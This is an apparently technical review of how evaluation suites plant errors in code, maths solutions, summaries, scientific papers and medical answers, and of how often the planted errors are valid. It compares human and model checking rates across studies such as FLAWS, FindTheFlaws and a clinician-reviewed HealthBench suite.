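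Language models have done worse at identifying equivalent mutants. In *Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging*, Straubinger, Kreis and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to write tests that would kill 7,380 mutants, or to declare a mutant equivalent. It declared 2,427 equivalent under at least one of the prompting methods. Tests it wrote for those same mutants killed 1,086 of them, and tests it wrote for other mutants killed 599 more. The researchers examined 122 of the remaining 742 and found that simple tests could kill 98. They estimate that only about 146 of the 2,427 (6%) were actually equivalent.

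A checking model that wrongly calls a mutant equivalent throws away a good test item, but wrongly calling one different adds a bad label, and some models do this often. Shu and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether pairs of programs behaved identically. Its published precision and recall imply that it called about 90% of the equivalent Java pairs and 95% of the equivalent C pairs different. The best of the smaller models that the researchers had trained on labelled pairs scored 86.6% for Java and 91.6% for C on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. GPT-4 scored 53.6% and 19.4% without examples. GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini are old models and current ones are probably better at this, but a failing test is still stronger evidence than any model's judgment.

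### How Meta avoids the problem

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's mutation system, ACH. A language model writes a faulty version of some code, called a mutant, aiming for a fault that the existing tests miss. The model then checks whether the mutant is equivalent to the original. If it seems not to be, the model tries to write a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant. Engineers see only the tests that do both, so an equivalent mutant wastes computing time but never reaches them. They accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed.

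The equivalence check can be imperfect because it only has to save computing time. Foster and colleagues examined 381 mutants by hand and found that 36% were equivalent. In 93 of the 381, the model had changed no working code and had only added a comment, such as a note that it was introducing a bug. These comments could mislead the checking model, which recognised only 47% of the equivalent mutants. Removing the comments and discarding identical programs raised this to 96%. A model that checks edited prose may be misled just as easily if it sees the editing model's description of the intended error.

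### What human review adds to a failed test

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five datasets of correct and flawed solutions for testing whether people and models can find errors. One covers programming, one covers mathematics and related subjects, and the others rely on experts in fields such as medicine and law.

The programming dataset, Python650, began with 650 competition problems. For half of them, the researchers used a correct program written by a person. For the other half, they asked GPT-4 to put a subtle bug into a correct program, and kept the result only if it failed one of the problem's existing tests. They also chose programs whose bugs GPT-4 failed to spot.

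Two programmers reviewed each solution. A reviewer who thought a program was wrong had to supply a test that it failed, and one who thought it was correct had to supply four that it passed. For 32 problems, the reviewers disagreed with each other or both disagreed with the original label, and a university lecturer with a doctorate in computer science decided. Recchia and colleagues don't report how many of the 32 labels changed, so 32 out of 650 (4.9%) is a rate of disagreement, not of label errors. Some of the disputes may have concerned the correct programs, because passing any number of tests doesn't rule out a bug.

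The researchers dropped two problems because the output depended on which Python interpreter ran the program. For example, a program that prints an unordered set of words can print them in a different order on different systems. In seven other cases, a reviewer found an important fault or ambiguity in the problem itself, so failing a test there may not prove that the answer was wrong.

Modified TheoremQA needed much heavier filtering. It started with 187 problems for which experts had written detailed solutions. The researchers used GPT-4 to insert an error into each solution, identify the step containing it and give the wrong answer that should result. They then reviewed every item by hand, rewrote many of them and kept 95. Some problems contained mistakes in the original data, some solutions had too little detail to verify, and in some cases GPT-4 hadn't introduced a reasonable error. Failed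 edits therefore account for only some of the 92 removals, but the total shows that a developer may have to discard about half the items even in mathematics.

Four of the 95 corrupted solutions still reached the right answer. This can happen when, for example, a student simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes. The result, 1/4, is correct, but the method is invalid and would turn 26/63 into 2/3. A grader that assesses reasoning should reject this solution, while one that checks only the final answer should accept it. If a developer labels all 95 solutions wrong and uses them to test an answer-only grader, a perfect grader will appear to miss 4.2% of the errors. The developer can avoid this by labeling the reasoning and the final answer separately.

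### Corrupting the reasoning and the answer separately

In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) built this separation into their test of the CoT-Pass@k metric. Under this metric, a model gets credit for solving a maths problem only if at least one of its k attempts reaches the right answer by reasoning that a judge model approves, so the metric is useful only if the judge detects bad reasoning.

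One study took 720 correct solutions to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese and made four flawed copies of each, using fixed rules rather than a language model. The first copy changes a number partway through the reasoning. The second deletes the last quarter of the reasoning and then restores the answer. The third changes only the final answer, and the fourth changes the answer's value everywhere it appears, so that the reasoning and the final answer agree. Each wrong number is close to the original, for example with two digits swapped. Three judges, including R1-distill, which the metric's designers used, then assessed every version.

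| Version of the solution | Accepted by V4-Flash | Accepted by Qwen3.6 | Accepted by R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the reasoning | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | about 85% | about 92% | about 87% |
| Final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Answer changed everywhere | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the reasoning had no measurable effect on any of the judges. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 usually rejected a wrong final answer, but they accepted it more often when the same wrong value also appeared throughout the reasoning, even though that version contains more errors. These two judges seem to check mainly whether the reasoning and the answer agree. R1-distill accepted most wrong answers in both cases.

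The labels for the two wrong-answer versions are reliable because the answer key shows that those answers are wrong. The label for a changed number in the reasoning is less reliable, because Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether each changed number affected later steps. Some may have been in side remarks that the solution never used.

Their conclusion holds even if many of the edits are harmless. If a judge treats harmless edits like unedited solutions, only the real errors can raise its rejection rate. For V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, the 95% intervals put this rise at no more than 1.5 percentage points. So even if half of the edits were harmless, these judges would reject solutions with real errors at most 3 points more often than unedited ones. If they rejected harmless edits more often than unedited solutions, the difference would be smaller still.

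### Errors that tests don't show

Keeping only errors with a witness makes the labels more reliable, but it also changes which errors the suite contains, and how much it does so depends on the tests. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) gave language models a correct program and its basic tests, asked for a bug that those tests would miss, and ran the resulting mutants on a far larger set of tests. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems with about eight basic tests each, 87.7% of the mutants passed every basic test but failed at least one of the extra ones. On MBPP, another problem set, the figure was 79.1%. A developer with only the basic tests would have found no witness for any of these bugs and discarded them all. Kiele and colleagues call a mutant that passes both sets of tests "undetected" rather than equivalent, because a stronger test might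 still expose a fault.

Meta's system, ACH, also leaves many real faults without a test that exposes them. It produced 571 tests from 4,660 mutants that its checking model had judged non-equivalent. In the sample that Foster and colleagues examined by hand, about three-quarters of the mutants with that verdict were non-equivalent. If the same was true of the 4,660, ACH found no test for most of the real faults. This is acceptable for Meta, which wants useful tests and can ignore the mutants that yield none. But a suite of flawed answers built the same way would leave out most of the real errors, probably including the hardest ones to expose.

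Keeping only the edits that fail a test can make a grader look better than it is. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 edits, of which 800 fail a test, 100 are real errors that no test exposes, and 100 are harmless. A grader catches 95% of the errors that fail a test and 60% of those that don't. If the developer keeps only the 800, every label is right and the grader scores 95%, but it catches 91% of all 900 real errors.

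Ordinary tests are especially likely to miss security holes that only a carefully chosen input would expose, and faults that occur only when two processes run at the same moment. In mathematics, recomputing the final value won't reveal that a proof skips a necessary case. Python650's developers chose bugs that GPT-4 had overlooked, which makes the dataset harder, but each bug still had to make an existing test fail.

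Developers can recover some of the missing errors by writing more tests before discarding any edits and running every test on every edited program. In the GPT-4o mini experiment, tests written for other mutants killed 599 that the model had declared equivalent and failed to kill directly. Experts can also examine a random sample of the edits that still have no witness to estimate how many real errors the suite leaves out.

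## Planted errors in open-ended text and how many survive checking

A person or another model has to read an edited summary or research paper to decide whether the edit made it wrong, because nobody can run prose against a set of tests. The share of edits that pass this check depends on who reads them, how much of the original the reader sees, and whether the reader can answer "unclear".

### Two early protocols

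*LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023) introduced SummEdits, a test of whether a model notices that a summary contradicts its source document. An annotator first read each document and its seed summary, and rejected the pair if the summary was badly written or contradicted the document. Only 58% of the pairs passed. ChatGPT had written the seed summaries in five of the ten subject areas, and 17.8% of those summaries contained a factual contradiction. Without this step, many planted errors would have gone into summaries that were already wrong.

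ChatGPT then made small edits to the surviving summaries, and the same annotator labelled each result consistent, inconsistent or borderline. The researchers removed the borderline cases, about 6% of the edits, where the edit made the summary unclear or its effect was a matter of interpretation. Of the 6,348 edited summaries that remained, 37% were still consistent with their documents. The protocol allows harmless edits as well as harmful ones, so the 37% is not a failure rate.

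When more than one annotator labelled the same item, their agreement averaged 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.92 when Laban and colleagues left out every item that any annotator had called borderline. Some of that rise is automatic, because people agree more once the items they hesitate over are gone. The filter also works best when several people check each item, and the protocol guaranteed a second annotator for only a fifth of the items in each subject area. For the rest, one confident annotator was enough to keep an item that others might have called borderline. With this mix of labels, even a kappa of 0.92 means that two annotators disagree on roughly 4% of the items.

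SummEdits took about 150 hours to annotate and cost about $3,000, or $300 per subject area. Laban and colleagues estimate that an older method, in which each summary takes 30 minutes to check, would have cost $6,000 per area. Annotators spent less than a minute and a half on each SummEdits item, because someone who has read a document once can judge dozens of small edits to its summary. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 88.9% when it could also see the seed summary, and therefore what had been changed, compared with an estimated 90.9% for people.

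Doddapaneni and colleagues had students compare every edited answer in their 2024 suite, FBI, with the original. The students had at least a bachelor's degree and a good knowledge of research on language models. They sorted the edits into valid, invalid and score-invariant, meaning that the text had changed but not in a way that should lower the score. GPT-4-turbo, which wrote the edits, sometimes strayed from the intended error and sometimes produced the wrong style of error. It also sometimes explained the error correctly but left it out of the answer, which a checker who read only the explanation would have missed.

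The researchers used the harmless edits as clean controls. Failed edits like these are the right controls for the correction formula. But the 516 controls among FBI's 2,400 items also include paraphrases that Gemini 1.5 Pro was asked to write, so 516 is not the number of failed edits. People checked only a sample of those paraphrases. A grader is probably more likely to pass a deliberate paraphrase than a failed edit, so its false-alarm rate on the mixture may be too low for the formula.

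### Gates, validators and marked-up text

*Eval-Pair Matrix* plants errors in the source documents. A model picks a fact that the answer to a question depends on and replaces it throughout the supplied passages. In one record, a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games becomes a 35% rise. Three models then answer the question from the altered passages, and the judges compare their answers with the original ones.

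Each alteration must pass five checks, which a model applies with the help of a program that searches for traces of the original fact. The new value must be of the right type and fit the grammar. It must also change the faithful answer to the question. All the rewritten passages must support the new claim, none may reveal the old value, and the original passages must contradict the new claim. Of 300 records in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, 275 passed and 25 (8.3%) failed. The failures included 8 of the 64 changed numbers and 3 of the 12 changed locations, but none of the 46 changed causes.

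One of the failed records was about the benefits and risks of Ethereum for long-term investors. The editing model had changed a count of past upgrades from two to seventeen, and the record failed three gates, including the one that requires the answer to change. The 300 records had already been selected from three models' proposals, so 8.3% may not be the failure rate of the raw edits.

An alteration can pass all five gates and still not produce a wrong answer. About 44% of the answers did not adopt the false claim, because the model refused, relied on its own knowledge or wrote about something else. GPT-5.4 labelled each answer by whether it had adopted the claim, and one person audited 88 of the resulting verdicts. In three of nine apparent misses, the answer had not adopted the false claim, so the judge had missed nothing. Only one of 23 apparent successes had the same labelling error.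 The sample was small and targeted, but the results fit the expectation that wrong labels are more common among a good grader's misses than among its successes.

The same audit found that none of 25 apparent false alarms were real. In 22 of them, the judge had caught an error other than the planted one. For example, one answer avoided the planted claim about the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) but credited the SEC with a lease-accounting rule that the source attributes to another body. An answer without the planted error may therefore contain other errors that make it unsuitable as a clean control.

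In *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), two annotators checked every edit that passed the automatic filters. The paper's suite tests judges of research agents, which are AI systems that search for information in many steps and then write a cited report. It contains 472 pairs of original and edited text, with errors planted in the reports or in the record of the search. The filters removed pairs with no real change, garbled text or stray formatting. The annotators, who had graduate-level expertise in language processing, saw both versions side by side, with the differences in colour and a definition of the intended error. They checked that the edited version had the intended fault, that the original did not, and that the edit had caused no other serious fault, then labelled the edit valid, invalid or ambiguous. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.86, and they settled disagreements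 by discussion.

Marking the change saves time, but naming the intended error may make reviewers lenient. Forty of the pairs are supposed to show "shallow reflection", where the agent summarises its findings without noticing what is missing. An annotator who expects shallow reflection may see it in a paragraph that another reader would consider an ordinary summary. A high kappa doesn't rule this out, because both annotators received the same hint. A builder could measure the effect by having some reviewers judge the edited text without the hint.

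In RAND's *Judge Reliability Harness*, GPT-4o mini wrote most of the edits, Gemini 3 Pro checked that each had its intended effect, and a human reviewer could then accept, change or reject it. The reviewer changed nothing on three of the four benchmarks, but most of those edits were paraphrases or changes of layout or length. Only two of the three benchmarks included answers edited to reverse the verdict, about ten in each, and finding no fault in 20 such answers is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

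The fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, covers AI agents that receive harmful requests in multi-step tasks, so the editing model had to alter whole transcripts. Reviewers changed at least one message in 14 of the 16 transcripts that were supposed to violate the rubric, but in only 2 of the 16 that were supposed to satisfy it. The researchers attribute this mainly to the safety guardrails of GPT-4o, which did the editing. A reviewer might change a message just to make it more realistic, so a changed transcript did not necessarily have a wrong label. Still, the result suggests that edits to long transcripts need much more human work than edits to short answers.

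### Errors planted in scientific papers

Research papers are long and technical, and few people are qualified to check them. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in 74 papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics, to see how many of them AI review systems would find. A program picked out the equations, theorems, proofs and paragraphs where an error could go. Gemini 3 Flash chose among them, wrote the replacement text and explained how a careful reader could tell it was wrong. Another program then dropped edits that changed nothing, overlapped with other edits or garbled the formatting, which left 3,577 of the 3,670 edits.

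Claude Sonnet 4.6 then answered four yes-or-no questions about each edit:

1. Is the new text well formed when read on its own?
2. Is there something specific to judge it against, such as a value stated elsewhere in the paper or an obvious flaw in method?
3. Does the edit contradict that evidence?
4. Is the change merely cosmetic, such as a renamed variable?

An edit survived if the answers were yes, yes, yes and no. The middle two questions check for another passage that the edited one contradicts, which is close to a failing test. But Claude saw only the edited passage, 200 characters on either side of it, and up to five short excerpts from elsewhere in the paper. After this stage and the removal of duplicates, 3,365 errors remained.

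One author then audited 40 of the edits, ten from each of four types: small changes to equations, false claims, faulty reasoning and flawed experiments. The auditor saw the original text, the replacement, Gemini's explanation and Claude's evidence, and judged 33 edits valid (82.5%), 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors.

Most of the seven doubtful edits were of two kinds. In some, the editing model replaced only part of a number. In one case it replaced the multiplication sign in 5 × 10⁻⁶, so the paper read "5 × 10⁻¹² 10⁻⁶". Claude's first question was supposed to catch malformed text, but it covered only the replacement, which can look fine on its own. Other edits changed a factual claim that no passage contradicted, which left the paper with an unsupported statement that a reader could not prove false.

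Because the audit covered only 40 edits, the 95% interval for the valid share is wide, from roughly 68% to 91%. The sample included ten edits of each type, although faulty reasoning accounts for only 221 of the 3,365 errors. The auditor accepted 8 of the 10 equation edits, 7 of the false claims, and 9 each of the reasoning and experimental errors. Weighting these rates by how common each type is gives a valid share of about 80%. The true share may be lower, because the auditor was one of the authors and read the argument against each edit before judging it. Nguyen and colleagues leave to future work a larger audit by subject specialists, of the kind clinicians have begun to do for medical answers.

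### What the audit does to the best score

The best system, OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, found 71.6% of the planted errors. If 5% of them are not errors and the system flagged none of those, it found 71.6 / 0.95, or about 75%, of the rest. Removing the ambiguous edits too, on the same assumption, gives 71.6 / 0.825, or about 87%. Both figures come from the usual correction formula with the false-alarm rate set to zero. Other assumptions give very different results:

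| Edits removed from the suite | How many of the removed edits the system had flagged | Corrected recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.6% |
| Not errors (5%) | None | 75% |
| Not errors and ambiguous (17.5%) | None | 87% |
| Not errors and ambiguous (17.5%) | The same share as of the rest | 71.6% |
| Not errors and ambiguous (17.5%) | All | 66% |

The 87% is an upper bound, and the system probably does worse. A reviewer could easily notice a malformed number or object to an unsupported claim, and either comment might count as a detection. For a detection to count, the system had to quote the edited passage, and a model had to judge that its explanation matched the planted error.

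The results for false claims also suggest that the system flagged some of the doubtful edits. It found 83.3% of the planted false claims, but the auditor accepted only seven out of ten as valid. If 30% of the claims really are doubtful, the system must have flagged at least 44% of those, though ten items are too few to establish the 30%. The pooled results also suggest this, because the six models running in OpenAIReview together found 83.3% of all the errors, slightly more than the share that the auditor considered valid.

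Bad labels can't explain the system's weakest result, though. It found only 47.3% of the changes to equations, and even if it missed every doubtful change, excluding those would raise the figure to only 59%.

An audit of 40 edits is also too small to show whether the best system misses a quarter of real errors or almost none. If the valid share is 91%, the top of its interval, the ceiling falls from 87% to 79%. If the share is 68%, the ceiling is 100%.

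### Errors aimed at a paper's main claims

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted errors targeting papers' central claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each listed the main claims of 623 papers from ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, and wrote one error to undermine each claim, which produced 13,179 errors. A fresh copy of the same model then checked for edits that openly announced a mistake or merely pointed out an existing limitation of the paper. Given the claim, the new text, the explanation and the paper's full source, it rejected 66 edits, or 0.5%.

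The researchers wanted hard errors, so they had the same model drop those it considered too easy and then try to find the rest. They discarded every error it found. After this stage, 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT-5's were left. The final benchmark has 713 errors, with at most one from each model in any paper.

Like a good set of tests run on mutants, this filter removes mostly real errors, so bad labels make up a larger share of what remains. Gemini's search reduced the number of planted errors from 2,971 to 1,560. If Gemini flagged none of the acceptable edits, and these made up 5% of the set before the search, they would have made up about 10% after it.

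People then checked 118 of the errors, one by each model in each of 59 papers. They judged 53 of Gemini's 59 valid (90%) and 57 of GPT-5's (97%), a difference that could easily be chance. The eight invalid edits restated an assumption, reframed a simplification or pointed out a limitation that the paper already had. The checking model had been told to reject edits that only pointed out an existing limitation, but it accepted these.

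For 29 of the papers, two machine learning researchers labelled each error independently, and they never disagreed about whether an error was valid. Only one of the 58 errors was invalid, so this is weak evidence that they would agree on bad edits. Both researchers accepted all 29 of Gemini's errors, so its six invalid ones must have been in the other 30 papers, unless someone changed their mind. A random choice of 29 papers would avoid all six only about 1% of the time. This could be luck, or the researchers may have applied a more lenient standard in the detailed labelling of these 29 papers.

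Invalid planted errors have little effect on the scores here. GPT-5, the best reviewer, found 39.1% of the planted errors when it could name ten suspect passages per paper. Removing the invalid ones would raise its score to 42% at most.

In the human check by Xi and colleagues, 93% of the planted errors were judged valid, compared with 82.5% in the audit by Nguyen and colleagues. Much of the gap may arise because Xi and colleagues report only valid and invalid errors, while the auditor for Nguyen and colleagues could also answer "ambiguous". Counting the five ambiguous edits as valid would raise that audit's share to 38 of 40, or 95%.

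### Severity levels and omissions

Two benchmarks from 2026 take opposite approaches to the severity of planted errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, and set the severity of each error in advance. They made three flawed copies of each paper, and each copy normally contained four errors: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one of a more general kind. Across the three copies, each type of error appeared once in a subtle form, once in a clear form and once in a blatant form. A subtle numerical error might be a figure that differs in the second decimal place between the abstract and the body, while a blatant one might be percentages that add up to more than 100.

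A model wrote each error at a requested level, from subtle to blatant, and a mechanical validator either accepted the error or sent it back for another attempt. The level therefore records what the model was asked to write, and the researchers say that it is comparable within a type of error but not across types. Detection rose from subtle to blatant for most systems and types, which suggests that the levels track how noticeable the errors are. Some of that rise could also come from acceptable edits mislabeled as errors, since a small discrepancy is more likely to be acceptable rounding. For example, if a fifth of the subtle edits are acceptable, and a system rightly passes those but catches 60% of the real subtle errors, its measured detection rate is 48%.

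"Subtle" and "blatant" also describe how easy an error is to spot, not how much it matters. Percentages that add up to 104 are easy to spot but may come from a harmless slip in a minor table, while a slightly misquoted measurement is hard to spot and could mislead anyone who reuses it. The examples of subtle errors also include a typo, which a reviewer might reasonably decide not to mention.

When a system criticises an unedited paper, which serves as a clean control, Zubeldia and colleagues check whether the criticism is correct, mistaken or ambiguous rather than assuming it is wrong. Depending on the subject, they use a panel of models, a calculation or an algebra program. This guards against the problem in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, where real faults looked like false alarms, although the panel can also be wrong.

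In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers without assigning severity levels. Litvak worked with Claude, starting from a list of 62 types of error. The models caught nearly all of the first set because it was so basic, so Litvak made the errors harder, partly by deleting text. Litvak spot-checked the errors, revised them repeatedly and asked Claude about unclear cases, but did not check all 100 by hand and accepts that a few may not be valid errors.

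The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all deletions. One deletion removed a paper's statement about preregistration (publishing the analysis plan in advance) and its assurance that it had reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. Litvak argues that a careful reviewer would ask about this. But the edited paper contains no false sentence, and many respectable papers have no such statement, so whether the deletion is an error depends on what the journal requires.

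No system flagged these seven deletions, but that doesn't show whether they are hard errors or mislabelled negatives. If all seven were acceptable, the best score would rise from 71% to 76% and the pooled score from 93% to 100%. Litvak points out that the best score is very close to the 71.6% that Nguyen and colleagues found. The match is weak evidence for either figure, because the two suites could contain different shares of bad labels, and the best system in both used GPT-5.5.

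### What automated checks catch

Three of the suites have figures for how many edits a check rejected:

| Suite | Who or what checked | Edits checked | Rejected or doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Eval-Pair Matrix* | A model and a program, using five gates | 300 | 25 (8.3%) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | A program, for unchanged, overlapping or garbled text | 3,670 | 93 (2.5%) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | A model with four questions, plus removal of duplicates | 3,577 | 212 (5.9%) |
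| Nguyen and colleagues | One author | 40 | 7 (17.5%) |
| Xi and colleagues | A model, for invalid errors | 13,179 | 66 (0.5%) |
| Xi and colleagues | A program, for edits with no matching passage | 5,095 | 766 (15%) |
| Xi and colleagues | People | 118 | 8 (6.8%) |

Automated checks are good at finding malformed or missing edits. The program in the sixth row searched each paper for the passage that the edit was meant to replace. It dropped the edit when nothing in the paper was similar enough, often because the model had invented the passage. People would find this search tedious. They would also struggle to confirm that no trace of the original fact remains when a model has rewritten as many as 14 passages, as happened in *Eval-Pair Matrix*. But a program can miss a malformed edit if it checks only the replacement and not the finished sentence, as the duplicated exponent shows.

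Models are less reliable at deciding whether the new text is really wrong. In the FLAWS pipeline, the checking model rejected 0.5% of the edits, and people later found 7% of the remaining edits invalid. FLAWS searched for hard errors, which probably accounts for some of the difference. But the pipeline of Nguyen and colleagues did not select for difficulty, and the auditor still doubted more than a sixth of the edits that Claude had passed.

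The edits that passed checking were mostly fluent and on topic. They restated a limitation or made a claim that nothing else in the paper contradicted. To reject such an edit, the checker has to know which limitations the paper already states and what a competent reader would accept without proof.

A low rejection rate from a checking model is therefore weak evidence that the edits are sound. A developer who can have humans check only a few dozen edits should choose them at random from those the model passed, since those are the ones that go into the suite.

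## Planted errors reviewed by clinicians, lawyers and scientists

Professionally trained reviewers can recognise when an edit that looks wrong to a layperson is acceptable in practice. They can also disagree with each other, and they sometimes answer a different question from the one the developer intended. Both happened when clinicians reviewed the medical suite built by Farrow and colleagues.

### How the clinicians reviewed the errors

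Farrow and colleagues took the suite's 13 types of planted error from published accounts of how medical models fail and revised them with a panel of clinicians. A program limits what each type of edit can change. A dosage error can replace at most six tokens (words or parts of words). An invented citation can add text but must keep almost all of the original wording, and an omission must consist almost entirely of deletions.

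The checking model's instructions use the blood-pressure edit discussed earlier, from 130/80 to 135/85, as an example of a change too minor to affect the patient's management. The stated reasons are that guidelines normally vary by this much and that the patient in the example has a more urgent potassium problem. Yet the paper's list of error types uses the same edit to illustrate a threshold error. Whether this edit belongs in the suite depends on the patient, even within one pipeline.

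For the clinical review, Farrow and colleagues drew 117 HealthBench pairs from the edits that had passed, nine of each type. The 12 reviewers were five doctors, four medical students, two senior physiotherapists and a clinical pharmacist. For each pair, two reviewers independently compared the edited answer with the original, with the edit highlighted, and said whether it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

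Reviewers answered yes in 80.3% of the 234 reviews, and the two reviewers agreed on 81 of the 117 pairs (69.2%). These figures imply that both said yes to 76 pairs, both said no to 5, and they split on 36. A developer who kept only the pairs with two yes answers would discard 35% of all pairs, although both reviewers said no to only 4%.

| Planted error | Reviews answering yes | Pairs agreed, of 9 | Rubric score fell | Questions with no relevant criterion |
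|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dosage | 100% | 9 | 20% | 72% |
| Wrong threshold or target | 100% | 9 | 16% | 88% |
| Under-triage (advice to wait when care is needed) | 100% | 9 | 73% | 24% |
| Missed contraindication (a treatment unsafe for this patient) | 94% | 8 | 57% | 47% |
| Wrong treatment | 94% | 8 | 61% | 45% |
| Omission of a critical step | 94% | 8 | 34% | 35% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 7 | 31% | 41% |
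| Overgeneralisation | 67% | 5 | 20% | 64% |
| Failure to seek information | 56% | 5 | too few pairs | 33% |
| Over-triage (urgent care for a minor problem) | 72% | 4 | 47% | 47% |
| Additional, unsupported diagnosis | 72% | 4 | 19% | 80% |
| Overconfidence | 67% | 3 | 18% | 79% |
| Fabricated evidence | 50% | 2 | 19% | 95% |

The last two columns come from a larger set of 1,921 HealthBench pairs. Farrow and colleagues identified the relevant criteria by having three models judge whether each question-specific criterion dealt with the content the edit changed, and taking the majority view.

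### Why four types of error split the reviewers

Farrow and colleagues identify fabricated evidence, overconfidence, additional diagnosis and over-triage as the contested types. Reviewers agreed on 36.1% of pairs of these types, compared with 84% for the other nine types.

A dosage error replaces the right dose with another, so a patient who follows the answer takes the wrong amount of the drug. A threshold error changes the number used to decide whether to act at all. Reviewers also had little trouble recognizing the error in an answer about a child's ear infection, where the editing model had replaced "acetaminophen or ibuprofen" with "aspirin". A medical student named the danger as Reye's syndrome, a rare and serious illness, and a physiotherapist wrote that aspirin could harm the child.

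The contested errors often don't change the original advice. In the hair-transplant answer with the invented registry study, a physiotherapist said no because the answer already explained the risks and benefits thoroughly, but a doctor said yes because the patient might be more likely to consent. If an answer about pneumonia adds that the patient may also have chronic lung disease, the treatment for pneumonia stays the same, but the patient may have more tests.

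Over-triage is harder to explain this way. Sending someone with a tension headache to the emergency department changes their management. Farrow and colleagues report that most reviewers thought over-triage unlikely to harm a patient, yet in 72% of the reviews the reviewer said it could change diagnosis or management. Some of the reviewers who said it could not may have been answering a question about harm. A developer could avoid this by asking about harm and management separately.

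The checking model also applied a looser standard than the reviewers. Its instructions allow some types of error to count as consequential because they create false confidence or distract from the real problem. The clinicians' question did not include this exception, so a clinician could answer no for an edit that the model had correctly passed under its instructions.

The division into nine clear types and four contested ones is only approximate. Reviewers agreed on only five of nine pairs for overgeneralisation and five of nine for failure to seek information, though both count as clear. Without those two, agreement rises to 58 of 63 pairs (92%). The 84% agreement across all nine clear types is also not far above chance. Reviewers said yes 87% of the time for these types, so two people answering independently at that rate would agree on about 77% of pairs. Farrow and colleagues put the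 chance-corrected agreement at 0.29, with an interval from just below zero to 0.57.

Reviewers agreed least on fabricated evidence, which is also the most common type in the suite, accounting for 436 of the 1,921 HealthBench pairs. Weighting each type by its frequency lowers agreement slightly, to about 66%, and the share of yes answers to about 79%.

None of these figures measures the share of edits that are false. The seed answers were unverified, so an edit might correct a wrong dose, and a reviewer would still be right to answer "yes" to the question about management. The reviewer could have noted the correction in the optional comments, but that would not change the count of yes answers.

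### Errors that clinicians agree on and rubrics miss

The flawed answer scored lower on the rubric in 31.1% of the HealthBench pairs, the same in 57.7% and higher in 11.2%. On HealthBench Professional, which covers tasks that clinicians bring to a model, 89.2% of pairs tied. Its rubrics average about two criteria per question, compared with eleven on HealthBench.

Clinical agreement was a poor guide to which errors the rubrics would catch. The reviewers were unanimous about under-triage, wrong dosages and wrong thresholds, but the rubric score fell for 73% of under-triage errors and only 20% of dosage errors and 16% of threshold errors. Farrow and colleagues argue that this is because a doctor writing a rubric can foresee that a question about chest pain needs a criterion on urgent care, but can't list every number that a model might get wrong. The last column of the table supports this,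 since under-triage errors usually had a relevant criterion and dosage and threshold errors usually had none.

Trivial edits can't explain all the ties. As with the threshold errors, with nine unanimous pairs, up to 28% of the dosage errors could still be trivial. But 68.5% of the dosage pairs tied, so even if 28% were trivial, at least 40% of the pairs combined a consequential edit with an unchanged score.

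Some of the drops in score may be due to chance. In 11.6% of the dosage pairs, the flawed answer scored higher than the original. When Farrow and colleagues regraded the HealthBench answers with the same grader on another day, the outcome changed for 13% of pairs, for example from a tie to a drop. Part of the 20% detection rate for dosage errors probably comes from this variation in grading.

Farrow and colleagues also tried adding criteria that named each type of error. The grader applied the criterion for fabricated evidence to 90.6% of the answers with an invented study and to only 1.1% of the matching originals. But when the researchers replaced the invented studies in 40 of the flawed answers with real ones they had verified, the grader still labeled 29 of 30 studies published after 2024 as fabricated, and 8 of 10 older ones. In one case, its stated reason was that 2026 was in the future,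 so the study could not exist.

The grader's false-alarm rate was therefore about 1% on clean controls but over 90% on acceptable edits that resembled the planted error, so a developer should not use the 1% figure in the correction formula.

### Asking scientists for the first error

In medicine, the reviewers mostly disagreed about how much an error mattered. Scientists can agree that a solution is wrong but disagree about where it goes wrong. GPQA Diamond Plus, one of the datasets in FindTheFlaws, adds a flawed solution to each question in the GPQA Diamond science test. Recchia and colleagues recruited 20 experts, 17 with doctorates in relevant fields, to revise drafts by GPT-4. The experts changed 165 of the 198 drafts and accepted the other 33.

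The instructions required an error subtle enough to fool a non-expert with a calculator and time to search the internet. But the first error also had to be clear and unambiguous, so that other experts would ideally pick the same step. In 19 cases the researchers changed the answer options, most often because the expert could not write a convincing argument for any of the existing wrong ones. They also set aside seven questions on which their experts disagreed with the question's author.

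No second group of experts tried to locate the errors. The "expert baseline" for this task is a language model that sees both the correct solution and the flawed one and describes the first error. In the 2025 version of the study, its description matched the expert's 73.8% of the time. In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues used o3 as the baseline, and it matched 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the best model that saw only the flawed solution. When o3 saw both solutions in Modified TheoremQA, it matched 90.5% of the errors, so the first error seems to be easier to identify there.

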